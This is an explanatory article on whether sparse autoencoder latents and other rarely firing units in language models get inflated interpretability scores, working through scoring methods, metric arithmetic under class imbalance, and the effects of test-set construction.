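# Whether rarely firing units score as more interpretable than they are

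## How is the interpretability of a unit measured, and why might rarity matter?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Most of this work concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into long lists of numbers, and transforms those lists layer by layer to predict the next token. Researchers study single numbers from the lists, or weighted sums of them, to find out what each one responds to. Each such number or sum is called a unit. A unit is interpretable if a person can state in a phrase or a sentence when it is active, and the statement holds on new text.

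A large model has too many units for people to check by hand, so researchers score them for interpretability, mostly with the help of other language models. The latents of sparse autoencoders usually score higher than other units, and they are also inactive on nearly all text. It is hard to tell whether firing rarely contributes to their high scores, because there are good reasons why an interpretable unit might fire rarely.

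### Neurons, directions and latents

One kind of unit is the neuron, a single entry in one of the network's hidden layers. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron and score it. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

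Part of the trouble was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, a mix that no short phrase covers. Such neurons remain a problem, and *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a system built to separate them into distinct patterns and explain each pattern on its own.

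A popular hypothesis is that superposition is the cause. A layer with 512 neurons may have to represent far more than 512 properties of text. If most of those properties are absent at any given moment, the layer can represent each one with its own direction, a particular weighted mix of neurons, with a little interference when two occur together. If this hypothesis is right, researchers need to find those directions instead of interpreting individual neurons.

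Some methods of choosing directions don't depend on how often the directions are active. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and a researcher can also draw directions at random. Both methods give dense directions, whose values are non-zero on almost every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used both as baselines.

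The sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions that are mostly switched off. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder takes the model's activation vector x at one token and computes a non-negative number fᵢ for each entry in a large dictionary, setting any negative result to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the dictionary's directions dᵢ in those amounts:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

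where b is a constant. Each entry is a latent, and fᵢ is its activation. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), on total activity. The penalty makes it cheapest to account for each token with a few latents and leave the rest at zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a hard rule that keeps only the k largest latents on each token. Dictionaries can be very large: Bricken and colleagues trained ones with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

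SAEs have since become a common tool. They are trained to reconstruct their input accurately while keeping latent activity low, and nothing in the training objective measures whether latents match concepts or make sense to humans. *Latent Terms* (2026) states the usual hope that each latent will still map to a specific pattern or concept. Training strongly favors rare firing, which might distort comparisons of interpretability between latents and neurons.

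### Density, narrowness and L0

People confuse three quantities when they use the word "sparse". One is density, the fraction of tokens in ordinary text on which a unit is active. Density depends on both the unit and the corpus. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found that 15% of an SAE's 131,000 latents never fired on 10 million tokens of web text. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

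The fewer kinds of token or context activate a unit, the narrower it is. Cunningham and colleagues found latents that fire only on the word "the", and others that fire only on full stops. Bricken and colleagues found single-token latents that seemed to fire on every instance of their token. A latent that fired on every "the" and only on "the" would be about as narrow as a unit can get, but it would fire often because "the" is the most common word in English.

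Some units also fire rarely without being narrow, or at least without having a recognisable theme. Of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. They report that almost none of the latents in such ultralow-density clusters are interpretable, and suspect that the clusters are an artefact of training. Neel Nanda replicated the work on another small model and found a single input on which 95% of the ultra-rare latents fired at once.

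L0 is the average number of latents in a dictionary that are active on one token. It equals the sum of the latents' densities, so the mean density is L0 divided by the number of latents. Dictionaries with similar L0 can therefore have very different mean densities. For example, two SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used were both trained on layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, but one has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 36, while the other has about 131,000 and an L0 of 34. Their mean densities are roughly 0.22% and 0.026%, so latents in the larger dictionary fire about eight times less often on average.

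The mean can also hide large differences in how often latents fire. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that many latents in supposedly sparse dictionaries fire frequently, and that these often carry meaningful signals in the model's computation.

### From a latent to a score

Suppose an SAE latent fires on legal citations, such as "410 U.S. 113", and is active on one token in 5,000. To score it, a researcher first runs the language model and the SAE over a large corpus and records the latent's activation at every token. In 10 million tokens, the latent would fire about 2,000 times.

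A second language model, the explainer, then receives a sample of the passages where the latent fired. Paulo and colleagues show it 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens in brackets and their strengths listed underneath, and ask for a concise description of the pattern. The explainer might answer "citations of court decisions, especially volume and page numbers". Bills and colleagues had earlier used long columns of tokens and activation values instead. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) found in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that plainer layouts gave better explanations when the explainer was GPT-3.5 but made no clear difference when it was GPT-4. Paulo and colleagues also found that an explainer shown only the strongest activations tends to write a narrow explanation that misses weaker firings, while one shown the whole range sometimes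 writes something too vague to be useful.

From here on, the scoring model sees the explanation and some test text, and never the latent's real activations.

In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scoring model reads the explanation and a passage and predicts an activation for every token, typically from 0 to 10. For the citation latent, it should predict high activations for "410 U.S. 113" and zeros for the surrounding prose. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over all test tokens. Cunningham and colleagues report a real latent of this sort, which GPT-4 described as "legal terms and court case references". That description scored 0.19, so a sensible-looking description can track the activations rather badly.

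Simulation takes a lot of compute, so the test sets are small. Cunningham and colleagues used ten 64-token fragments per unit, or 640 tokens. The citation latent would fire an expected 0.13 times in that much ordinary text, so most such samples would contain no citation and there would be nothing to correlate. The usual remedy is a top-and-random set, which mixes the passages that activate a unit most strongly with passages drawn at random. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, trace this method to the original neuron work, where rare firing had already made random samples unrepresentative. Cunningham and colleagues used five fragments of each kind and required the unit's activation to vary somewhere even in the random ones.

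In detection, the scoring model predicts whether the latent fires on a whole passage, rather than token by token. It receives the explanation and five passages in shuffled order, and returns five digits, 1 for each passage on which it expects the latent to fire and 0 for the others. Paulo and colleagues tested each latent on 100 passages that activate it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not. The detection score is the share of correct answers. Guessing gives about 0.5, and randomly assigned explanations had a median score of 0.51. A scorer can do well on the citation latent by recognising passages from court opinions, without knowing which tokens activate it.

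Fuzzing tests an explanation at the level of tokens. The scoring model again gets the explanation and five passages, but some tokens in each passage are marked, and it must return 1 where the marks fit the explanation and 0 where they do not. In the version that the research group EleutherAI published in July 2024, the wrong marks are on tokens where the latent does not fire, in passages that activate it elsewhere. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents and their explanations, describes a variant that places random marks in passages where the latent does not fire at all. This variant is easier because an explanation that distinguishes legal text from cooking text may be enough, whereas in the EleutherAI version it has to distinguish the citation "410 U.S. 113" from "the court held that" a few words earlier.

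The three scores can disagree about the same explanation. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent for web addresses with query parameters, whose explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required recognizing whether the marked text was a link, while simulation required identifying which part of the link the latent fires on. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation was 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing and 0.44 between simulation and detection.

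Recent work mostly uses passage-level tests. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model explains each latent and another tries to tell new activating passages from random inactive ones. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) applies the protocol of SAEBench, a set of standard SAE tests, and reports how accurately the scorer classifies whole passages.

People can also rate units. In the rubric of Bricken and colleagues, a rater forms an interpretation of the unit and gives it up to 14 points based on their confidence in it, how well the activating tokens and the unit's effects on the model's predictions fit it, and how specific it is. The rater sees examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look interpretable when raters see only their strongest activations.

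### Three readings of the link

Latents as a group fire less often and score higher than neurons and dense directions, and there are signs of the same link within single dictionaries. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines a model that predicts protein structure, reports a band of frequently firing latents in which almost none was crisply interpretable. The link does not extend to the ultralow-density clusters. Where it does hold, it could arise in at least three ways.

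The scoring method may favour rare units. Suppose the explainer had described the citation latent as "legal text". That explanation would have high recall, because it covers nearly all of the latent's firings, but low precision, because the latent does not fire on most legal prose. Yet a hundred random inactive passages may include only one or two about law, so the low precision would barely affect the score. Gao and colleagues give a real example from the work on GPT-2, a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" scores high. They argue that this problem gets worse as latents become sparser and more specific. But the bias need not favour rare units on every metric. When the same team described latents by short patterns of tokens, very dense latents were trivially easy to explain.

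Rarely firing units may instead score high because they are narrow. They tend to fire on few kinds of thing, and it is easier to find a phrase that fits one kind than a phrase that fits twenty. The high score would then be deserved, because the phrase does predict when the unit will fire on ordinary text. But it would not show that the SAE has found the concepts the model uses, since any method that produced equally narrow units could be expected to score about as well.

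The reading most favourable to SAEs is that their latents fire rarely because each follows a single concept, and single concepts are rare in text. Bricken and colleagues built their method on the old hypothesis that many of the variables behind natural data are sparse, and their latent for Arabic script fits it. The latent fires rarely because Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in their data. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active.

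But rare firing does not guarantee a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues also trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses a toy model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token with certainty in a quarter of cases, but three tokens are equally likely in the rest, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, two tokens are equally likely in every case, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two meanings. SAEs minimise a different loss and need not behave this way, but the case shows that a low firing rate alone is not enough to make a unit follow one concept.

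Only the first of these readings is inflation, in which a unit scores higher because it is rare, even though its explanation predicts its firing on ordinary text no better. More than one reading can be true at once. The citation latent could follow a real concept, be narrow because citations are narrow, and still score somewhat higher than it should because the test contains hardly any other legal text.

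## How does a unit's firing rate change what a score can detect?

How much a score drops for an over-broad explanation, such as "legal text" for the citation latent, depends on how rarely the unit fires and can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Let p be the fraction of inputs, either tokens or whole passages, on which a unit fires. A scoring model uses the explanation to predict whether the unit fires on each input. Recall is the share of actual firings that the model predicts, and precision is the share of predicted firings that are correct. For an SAE latent, the data determine p. A dense direction is almost never zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for firing, which sets p. If they count the top 5% of values as firing, p is 0.05.

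### An explanation that covers twice too much

An explanation might cover every input on which a unit fires and an equal number on which it doesn't. If the unit fires on a fraction p of all inputs, the explanation covers 2p of them, with a recall of 1 and a precision of ½.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of active inputs that get a yes, and the share of inactive inputs that get a no. All active inputs get a yes, so that rate is 1. A fraction 1 − p of inputs is inactive, and a fraction p wrongly gets a yes, which leaves (1 − 2p)/(1 − p) as the share of inactive inputs with the right label. The average is

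balanced accuracy = ½ [1 + (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(2(1 − p)).

This gives 0.79 for a unit with p = 0.3 and 0.995 for a unit with p = 0.01, losses of 0.21 and 0.005. Yet the two explanations are equally imprecise, since each unit does not fire on half of the inputs its explanation covers. The detection score of Paulo and colleagues works the same way, because it is plain accuracy on a set with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, where plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

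More generally, an explanation that covers k times as many inputs as the unit fires on, including all the firings, scores 1 − (k − 1)p/(2(1 − p)). Such an explanation with a score of 0.95 covers about 1.23 times as many inputs as the unit fires on when p = 0.3, but about 100 times as many when p = 0.001. Its precision is 0.81 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

Small test sets can also miss overly broad explanations of rarely firing latents. Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of their data. They warn that random inactive passages cannot show whether a latent fires on a token in general or only in a particular context, because the token is unlikely to appear in them. Suppose a latent is active in 0.1% of passages and its explanation covers twice as many passages as it should. A hundred random inactive passages will contain, on average, 0.1 passages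 that the explanation wrongly covers, so about nine in ten such latents would get a perfect score. Finding no false alarms in 100 inactive passages is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which at p = 0.001 would mean a precision of only about 0.03.

Two other metrics give the same mistake a score that does not depend on density. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which here equals ⅔. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs where the unit is active and the explanation applies by the number where at least one of these is true, which gives p/2p, or ½. Neither metric counts the inputs on which the unit is silent and the explanation does not apply. These make up nearly all inputs for a rare unit, and they push balanced accuracy towards 1.

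Correlation over the full data lies in between. The unit and the label are both on for a fraction p of inputs, so their covariance is p − p × 2p = p(1 − 2p). Their variances are p(1 − p) and 2p(1 − 2p). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

correlation = √[(1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p))].

The correlation is 0.53 at p = 0.3 and 0.70 at p = 0.01, so the rarer unit scores somewhat higher. Most of the difference arises among dense units, since the correlation is already 0.67 at p = 0.1 and never rises above 0.71.

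Two more metrics apply when the scoring model gives graded answers instead of a yes or no. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random active input gets a higher score than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. With yes-or-no labels, it equals balanced accuracy, so it has the same weakness. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages the scoring model's precision as its threshold drops to catch more firings. For the over-broad explanation, AUPRC is ½ at any density.

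### Testing the metrics with extra and missing labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) based a systematic test of metrics on this kind of mistake. They show that almost all the evaluations in 19 earlier studies, from crowdsourced ratings to simulation, can be written as a comparison of two lists. One list holds the unit's activation on each input, and the other records whether the concept named in the explanation is present in that input. They then checked whether each of 18 metrics for comparing the lists falls when a correct explanation is damaged.

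The extra-labels test keeps every correct yes label and adds yes labels to random other inputs until there are about twice as many yes labels. For a unit that matches its concept perfectly, this is the same as the over-broad explanation above. The missing-labels test removes each yes label with probability ½, which leaves precision at 1 and cuts recall to ½. The tests represent two errors in real explanations, which can be too broad, like "animal" for a unit that fires on pets, or too narrow, like "dog" for the same unit.

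Oikarinen and colleagues put all metrics on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted a score as falling if it dropped by more than 0.001. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in both tests, on both real and simulated units. The simulated units matched their concepts perfectly and fired at five rates, from 0.499 to 0.0001. The real units came from eight settings, including image classifiers, detectors of bird features and the output neurons of two GPT-2 models.

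Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Eleven failed, and the results for two were inconclusive. Recall failed the extra-labels test completely, since adding yes labels can never lower it. The usual crowdsourced study, in which people judge whether an explanation fits a unit's strongest activations, measures only recall, so it shares this weakness. Precision failed the missing-labels test for the opposite reason, and plain accuracy failed both tests.

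Balanced accuracy and AUC passed the missing-labels test but not the extra-labels test. Extra labels lowered balanced accuracy for only 54% of real units and AUC for only 59%. Correlation fell for 99.9% of real units when calculated on all inputs, but for only 60% when calculated on a top-and-random set.

The results on simulated units point to rare firing as the cause. Balanced accuracy always fell by more than 0.001 at firing rates of 0.499, 0.1 and 0.01, and never did at 0.001 or 0.0001. The paper's appendix derives the same loss as above, p/(2(1 − p)), which approaches zero as p does. Top-and-random correlation follows a similar pattern. When its scores are converted back to the usual scale, extra labels lower it from 1 to about 0.94 at a firing rate of 0.1, to 0.995 at 0.01, and by less than 0.001 at 0.001. Correlation on all inputs, however, falls substantially even for the rarest units,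 to near 0.71, compared with about 0.67 at a rate of 0.1.

Results from real units fit this account. In the bird dataset, where every concept is present in at least 5% of images, extra labels lowered balanced accuracy for every unit. In GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, where the units were output neurons for the 500 most common tokens, extra labels lowered balanced accuracy for under 10% of units but lowered F1 for all of them. Evidently, even common tokens are rare enough to cause the problem, and most SAE latents should be harder cases.

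The exact percentages are only a rough guide, because they depend on how large a fall counts. For the output neurons of one image classifier, extra labels lowered balanced accuracy by more than 0.0001 in 99.8% of cases, by more than 0.001 in 23%, and by more than 0.01 in 4%. F1 fell in more than 98% of cases at all three thresholds. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a stricter definition that avoids choosing a threshold, under which a metric passes only if its score falls by more than some fixed amount however rare the unit is. Balanced accuracy fails this test for any fixed amount, while F1 passes for any amount below ⅓.

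The extra labels in this test are random, but an explanation that is too broad usually adds related things. "Animal" adds cats and horses to a unit for dogs, and these may activate it a little. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 1,000 image-class neurons, replacing each class with the smallest category that contains it in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They describe the results as essentially identical, and the same metrics do pass, but balanced accuracy looked better because it fell for 65% of neurons instead of none. This is likely because many of these categories are much more than twice as large as the class. Each class makes up 0.1% of the images, so a category of four classes would lower a perfectly matched unit's balanced accuracy by about 0.0015, which is just enough to count as a fall but far too little to affect a comparison of units.

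Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, as the researchers say. Cosine similarity passes, but it changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations, so units with a high average activation appear to match very general concepts. This is a serious drawback for comparisons that include dense directions. In a separate experiment on units with known correct explanations, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how reliably each metric ranked correct explanations above wrong ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, against 0.81 for F1, 0.80 for balanced accuracy and 0.66 for top-and-random correlation. Most of these units were in the final layers of their models, so the ranking may not carry over to SAE latents.

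A more important limit for the question of rarity is that both tests hold the firing rate p fixed, because each compares a good and a damaged explanation of the same unit. Comparing SAE latents with neurons means comparing units with different p, so a metric can pass both tests and still score rare units too high or too low relative to dense ones.

### Mistakes that occur at a fixed rate

The over-broad explanation produces fewer false alarms when the unit is rarer, because it covers twice as many passages as the unit fires on, and a rarer unit fires on fewer. But a scoring model may also misread the explanation, lose track of which passage it is judging or guess, and it may make these mistakes about as often for rare units as for common ones.

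Suppose that a scoring model says yes to 90% of active inputs and to 5% of inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925 at any density. Its precision on ordinary text is

precision = 0.9p/(0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)),

which is about 0.89 at p = 0.3, 0.15 at p = 0.01 and 0.02 at p = 0.001. F1 falls with it, from 0.89 to 0.26 to 0.03, and full-data correlation falls from 0.85 to 0.36 to 0.12. So the metrics that handle over-broad explanations well can make a rare unit look almost uninterpretable, even when the explanation is fine and the scoring model makes mistakes no more often than it does for a dense unit.

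The citation latent fires 2,000 times in 10 million tokens. If the same scoring model labelled every token, it would find 1,800 of those firings and raise about 500,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.4%. To reach moderate precision, its false-alarm rate would have to be lower than the latent's firing rate. When p = 0.001, for example, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% equals the firing rate and gives a precision of only 47%.

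People make this kind of mistake too. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) set out to measure correlation with human labels instead of asking people only about the strongest activations. On images with known labels, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If a concept were present in one image in 1,000, workers with that error rate would wrongly mark about 130 images as containing it for every image that does. A unit that matched the concept perfectly would then have a measured correlation of about 0.07 instead of 1.

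They used two methods to measure rare units at natural frequencies. A small uniform sample often contains no example of the concept, so they chose images on which the unit fires strongly and a cheap image model finds the concept, then weighted the results to correct for the biased selection. This cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30. They also treated each worker's answer as uncertain evidence. With a 13% error rate and a concept present in 1% of images, one yes raises the probability that the concept is present to only about 6%, and a second yes from another worker raises it to about 31%. Combining answers this way, starting from the image model's guess, cut the number of labels by a further factor of about five.

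The problem with fixed-rate mistakes also complicates the standard advice about metrics. Many researchers believe that AUPRC is better than AUC whenever positive cases are rare, and the extra-labels test seems to support them. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong as a general rule. They prove that for graded scores

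AUC = 1 − average of F, and AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of F/Y.

The averages are over the unit's firings, which are the positive cases. For each firing, F is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is at that firing's score, and Y is the share of all inputs that score above the threshold. AUC weights all false alarms equally, while AUPRC weights them more heavily when few inputs score above the threshold.

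The formula for AUPRC shows the effect of both kinds of mistake. With the over-broad explanation, F is p/(1 − p) and Y is 2p. They shrink together as the unit gets rarer, so AUPRC stays at ½. With the noisy scoring model, F stays at 0.05 for the firings it catches, while Y shrinks towards 0.05. F/Y therefore rises from 0.16 at p = 0.3 to 0.98 at p = 0.001, and AUPRC falls from 0.83 to 0.02.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter for the task, not on how rare the positives are. They also show that when positives are common in one group within a dataset and very rare in another, choosing models by AUPRC can favour improvements in the first group. Their examples concern groups of people, but a team that pooled test inputs from many units and tuned its explainer on the overall AUPRC could neglect rarely firing units for the same reason.

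### Which metrics favour rare units

The choice of test set matters as much as the choice of metric. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) points out that accuracy can be misleading for latents that are nearly always inactive, and reports F1 instead. But its F1 scores come from sets of 50 activating and 50 random inactive sequences, so half of the inputs are active by design. On such a set, the twice-too-broad explanation gets an F1 of 0.82 at p = 0.3 and 0.995 at p = 0.01, almost the same pattern as balanced accuracy. F1 penalizes over-broad explanations only if false alarms appear as often as in ordinary text, and a balanced set removes nearly all of them. Correlation has the same problem, rising from 0.63 to 0.99.

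The table compares the scores of a dense unit (p = 0.3) and a rare one (p = 0.001) under each kind of mistake. Each cell shows the dense unit's score on the left and the rare unit's on the right.

| Metric | Explanation covers twice too much | Explanation misses half the firings | 90% hits, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy; AUC with yes-or-no labels | 0.79 → 1.00 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
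| F1 on a balanced test set | 0.82 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| F1 on ordinary text | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.03 |
| IoU on ordinary text | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.81 → 0.02 |
| AUPRC on ordinary text | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.65 → 0.50 | 0.83 → 0.02 |
| Correlation on ordinary text | 0.53 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.85 → 0.12 |

Balanced accuracy, AUC and any metric calculated on a balanced set favour rare units when explanations are too broad, but not when explanations are too narrow or the scoring model makes mistakes at a fixed rate. On ordinary text, F1 and IoU treat rare and dense units alike when the mistakes are in the explanation, but give rare units much lower scores when the scoring is noisy. AUPRC does the same, except that it gives dense units a small advantage when explanations are too narrow. Correlation gives rare units a modest advantage when explanations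 are flawed and a large disadvantage when the scoring is noisy.

If the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay fixed as the firing rate p falls, precision must fall. If precision and recall stay fixed instead, the false-alarm rate must fall. A metric that stays constant in one case will therefore change in the other. A low F1 for a rare latent on ordinary text may reflect mistakes by the scoring model more than a bad explanation, and an explanation that is far too broad may still get a high detection score.

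An unweighted average over latents counts one that fires once in a million tokens as much as one that fires on every second token. Quirke and colleagues compared dictionaries whose latents can only be 0 or 1 with ordinary ones. The binary dictionaries did as well or better on the unweighted average of fuzzing scores, but the ordinary dictionaries came out slightly ahead when the researchers weighted each latent by how often it fires. The binary dictionaries contained more very frequent latents, including one that fired on over half of all tokens, and these tended to score badly. Weighting by frequency makes such latents count for more, but it does not correct inflation in the scores of individual rare latents, because those scores still come from balanced sets.

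Detection scores are biased towards rare units only if explanations are too broad. If most explanations of rare latents were precise, the high scores of those latents on balanced test sets would mostly be accurate.

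## What happens when test examples are drawn from a unit's strongest activations?

Random text is the fairest test of an explanation, but as the citation latent showed, a small sample may miss a rare unit's firings. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, scored units on five random excerpts of 64 tokens each, a test they took from the original neuron work. In those 320 tokens, a unit with a density of 0.3 fires 96 times on average, while one with a density of 0.001 fires 0.3 times. If firings were independent, 73% of such samples would contain no firings of the rarer unit, and the true share is probably higher because real firings tend to cluster.

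When a unit never fires in the sample, its correlation with the predictions is undefined, so researchers have to decide how to handle it. Bai and Ma left such neurons out when they plotted the distribution of scores. In a related case, where the scoring model predicts the same value for every token, Bricken and colleagues assigned a score of zero. These choices have little effect on dense units but can change the average score for rare ones.

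A larger random sample would solve the problem, but rarely firing units would require a lot of text. A unit with a density of 0.001 fires 20 times on average in 20,000 tokens, while one with a density of 0.00001 takes 2 million tokens to fire that often. Most pipelines instead pick test passages in which the unit is known to fire, often those where it fired most strongly.

### How much of a unit's range the top examples cover

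Suppose a pipeline records activations on 10 million tokens and keeps each unit's twenty strongest examples. If each example contains one firing, the twenty make up very different shares of what the unit does:

| Density | Firings in 320 random tokens | Firings in 10 million tokens | Share in the top twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96 | 3,000,000 | 0.0007% |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.001 | 0.32 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
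| 0.0002 (the citation latent) | 0.064 | 2,000 | 1% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0032 | 100 | 20% |

The test covers much of the activation range of the rarest unit in the table, but only the extreme top of the densest unit's range. How far above average the examples are depends on how the activations are distributed. If the distribution were exponential, the weakest of the twenty examples would be 1.6 times the unit's mean activation at a density of 0.00001, and 12 times the mean at 0.3.

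A test on a unit's strongest activations covers much of its activity only if the unit fires rarely even by the standards of SAEs. A latent of average density in the larger Gemma 2 dictionary fires about 2,600 times in 10 million tokens, so its twenty strongest activations are less than 1% of its firings. But Paulo and colleagues need 140 activating passages for each latent, more than a latent that fired only 100 times can supply.

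By itself, this difference in coverage puts rare units at a disadvantage. Their top examples include ordinary firings, which an explanation may get wrong, while a dense unit's top examples leave its ordinary firings out. But most tests that use top examples also include random text, which favors rare units.

### What the random half tests

Bills and colleagues reported scores on sets that mixed a neuron's strongest activations with random text, as well as on random text alone. Rare firing was one reason to include the strongest activations, and Atkinson and Feucht give another. A polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation, but Bills's team still wanted to know whether its method would work if someone solved polysemanticity. A neuron's strongest activations come closer to having a single theme, so the team made the test easier partly on purpose.

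Neurons in layer 10 averaged only 0.147, even on top-and-random sets. The team then searched for directions that would be easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the activations simulated from the explanation, and repeated this. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. Since the search optimised the same correlation that the team reported, this average is better evidence of how high the score can be pushed than of what GPT-2 represents.

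OpenAI described a score of 0.8 or more as meaning that the explanation accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than saying it predicts when the neuron fires. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the broader claim on the best-explained 0.6% of the neurons. The explanations had a precision of only 0.64, so the neurons did not fire on about a third of the inputs that their explanations covered.

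Bai and Ma summarise a caveat from the original work that top-and-random scoring penalises predictions that are too low more than those that are too high, and so tends to accept over-broad explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues later confirmed this failure with extra labels. Bricken and colleagues warned that because a sparse SAE latent does not fire on most random samples, a top-and-random set effectively tests whether the scoring model can tell the latent's large activations from zero. They considered purely random text the most principled test, but for accuracy drew half their own 60 nine-token examples from across each unit's range of activation.

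Their warning applies most to units of middling rarity, with densities of roughly 0.0001 to 0.001. For these units, the top examples are all extreme and nearly all the random excerpts contain no firings, so ordinary firings hardly appear in either half of the test. A more common unit, with a density of 0.3, fires about 96 times in five random excerpts, mostly at ordinary strength. An explanation that fits only its strongest activations will make many mistakes there, although correlation softens the penalty by giving those activations extra weight. A rarer unit, with a density of 0.00001, doesn't fire in the random excerpts, but its top examples include activations of ordinary strength. Judging by the averages and ranges that Paulo and colleagues report, a large share of SAE latents fall in or near the middle band, where the test is most lenient.

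Bai and Ma's results show how much the choice of test set can affect a comparison between latents and neurons. They trained small GPT-2-style models with one, two and three layers, and an SAE on each of the six layers. On random text, averaged over the six layers, neurons scored 0.028 and latents 0.025. On top-and-random sets, neurons scored 0.047 and latents 0.060. On sets modelled on those of Bricken and colleagues, neurons scored 0.104 and latents 0.167. With the same models and dictionaries, latents went from scoring slightly below neurons to scoring about 60% above them.

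All of these scores are close to zero, the language models were tiny, and the simulator was small, so the exact ratios aren't very reliable. The third test also gave the explainer more examples, which may have improved the explanations. But Bai and Ma point out that the third test's excerpts are only eight tokens long, and that this favours sparse units.

Short excerpts would raise the scores of rare units. Suppose a unit is simply on or off, and the scoring model from the previous section catches 90% of firings and raises false alarms on 5% of silent tokens. With five 64-token excerpts containing one firing each and five silent excerpts of the same length, fewer than 1% of tokens are active, and the correlation is 0.32. If the excerpts are short enough that one token in ten is active, the correlation rises to 0.75. A unit active on 30% of tokens gets 0.85. Cutting excerpts tightly around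 the firings therefore removes most of the disadvantage that rare units have when the scoring model makes mistakes at a fixed rate. This makes the comparison fairer if the mistakes come from the scoring model, but it also removes text that could show an explanation is too broad.

### Dense units also look interpretable at the top

Dense units could score as very interpretable if people judged them by their strongest activations alone. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They treated each of the 768 numbers in BERT's final-layer summary of a sentence as a neuron, and looked at the ten sentences that gave it the highest values. These units are dense because they have a value for every sentence.

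The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 suggested a clear explanation in each of three corpora, but none of the explanations fit the other two corpora. In a set of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top examples were questions about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out or handling documents, business cards and other objects.

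Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that activated a unit most strongly or sentences drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora. The annotators looked at only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but the difference from randomly drawn sentences is large.

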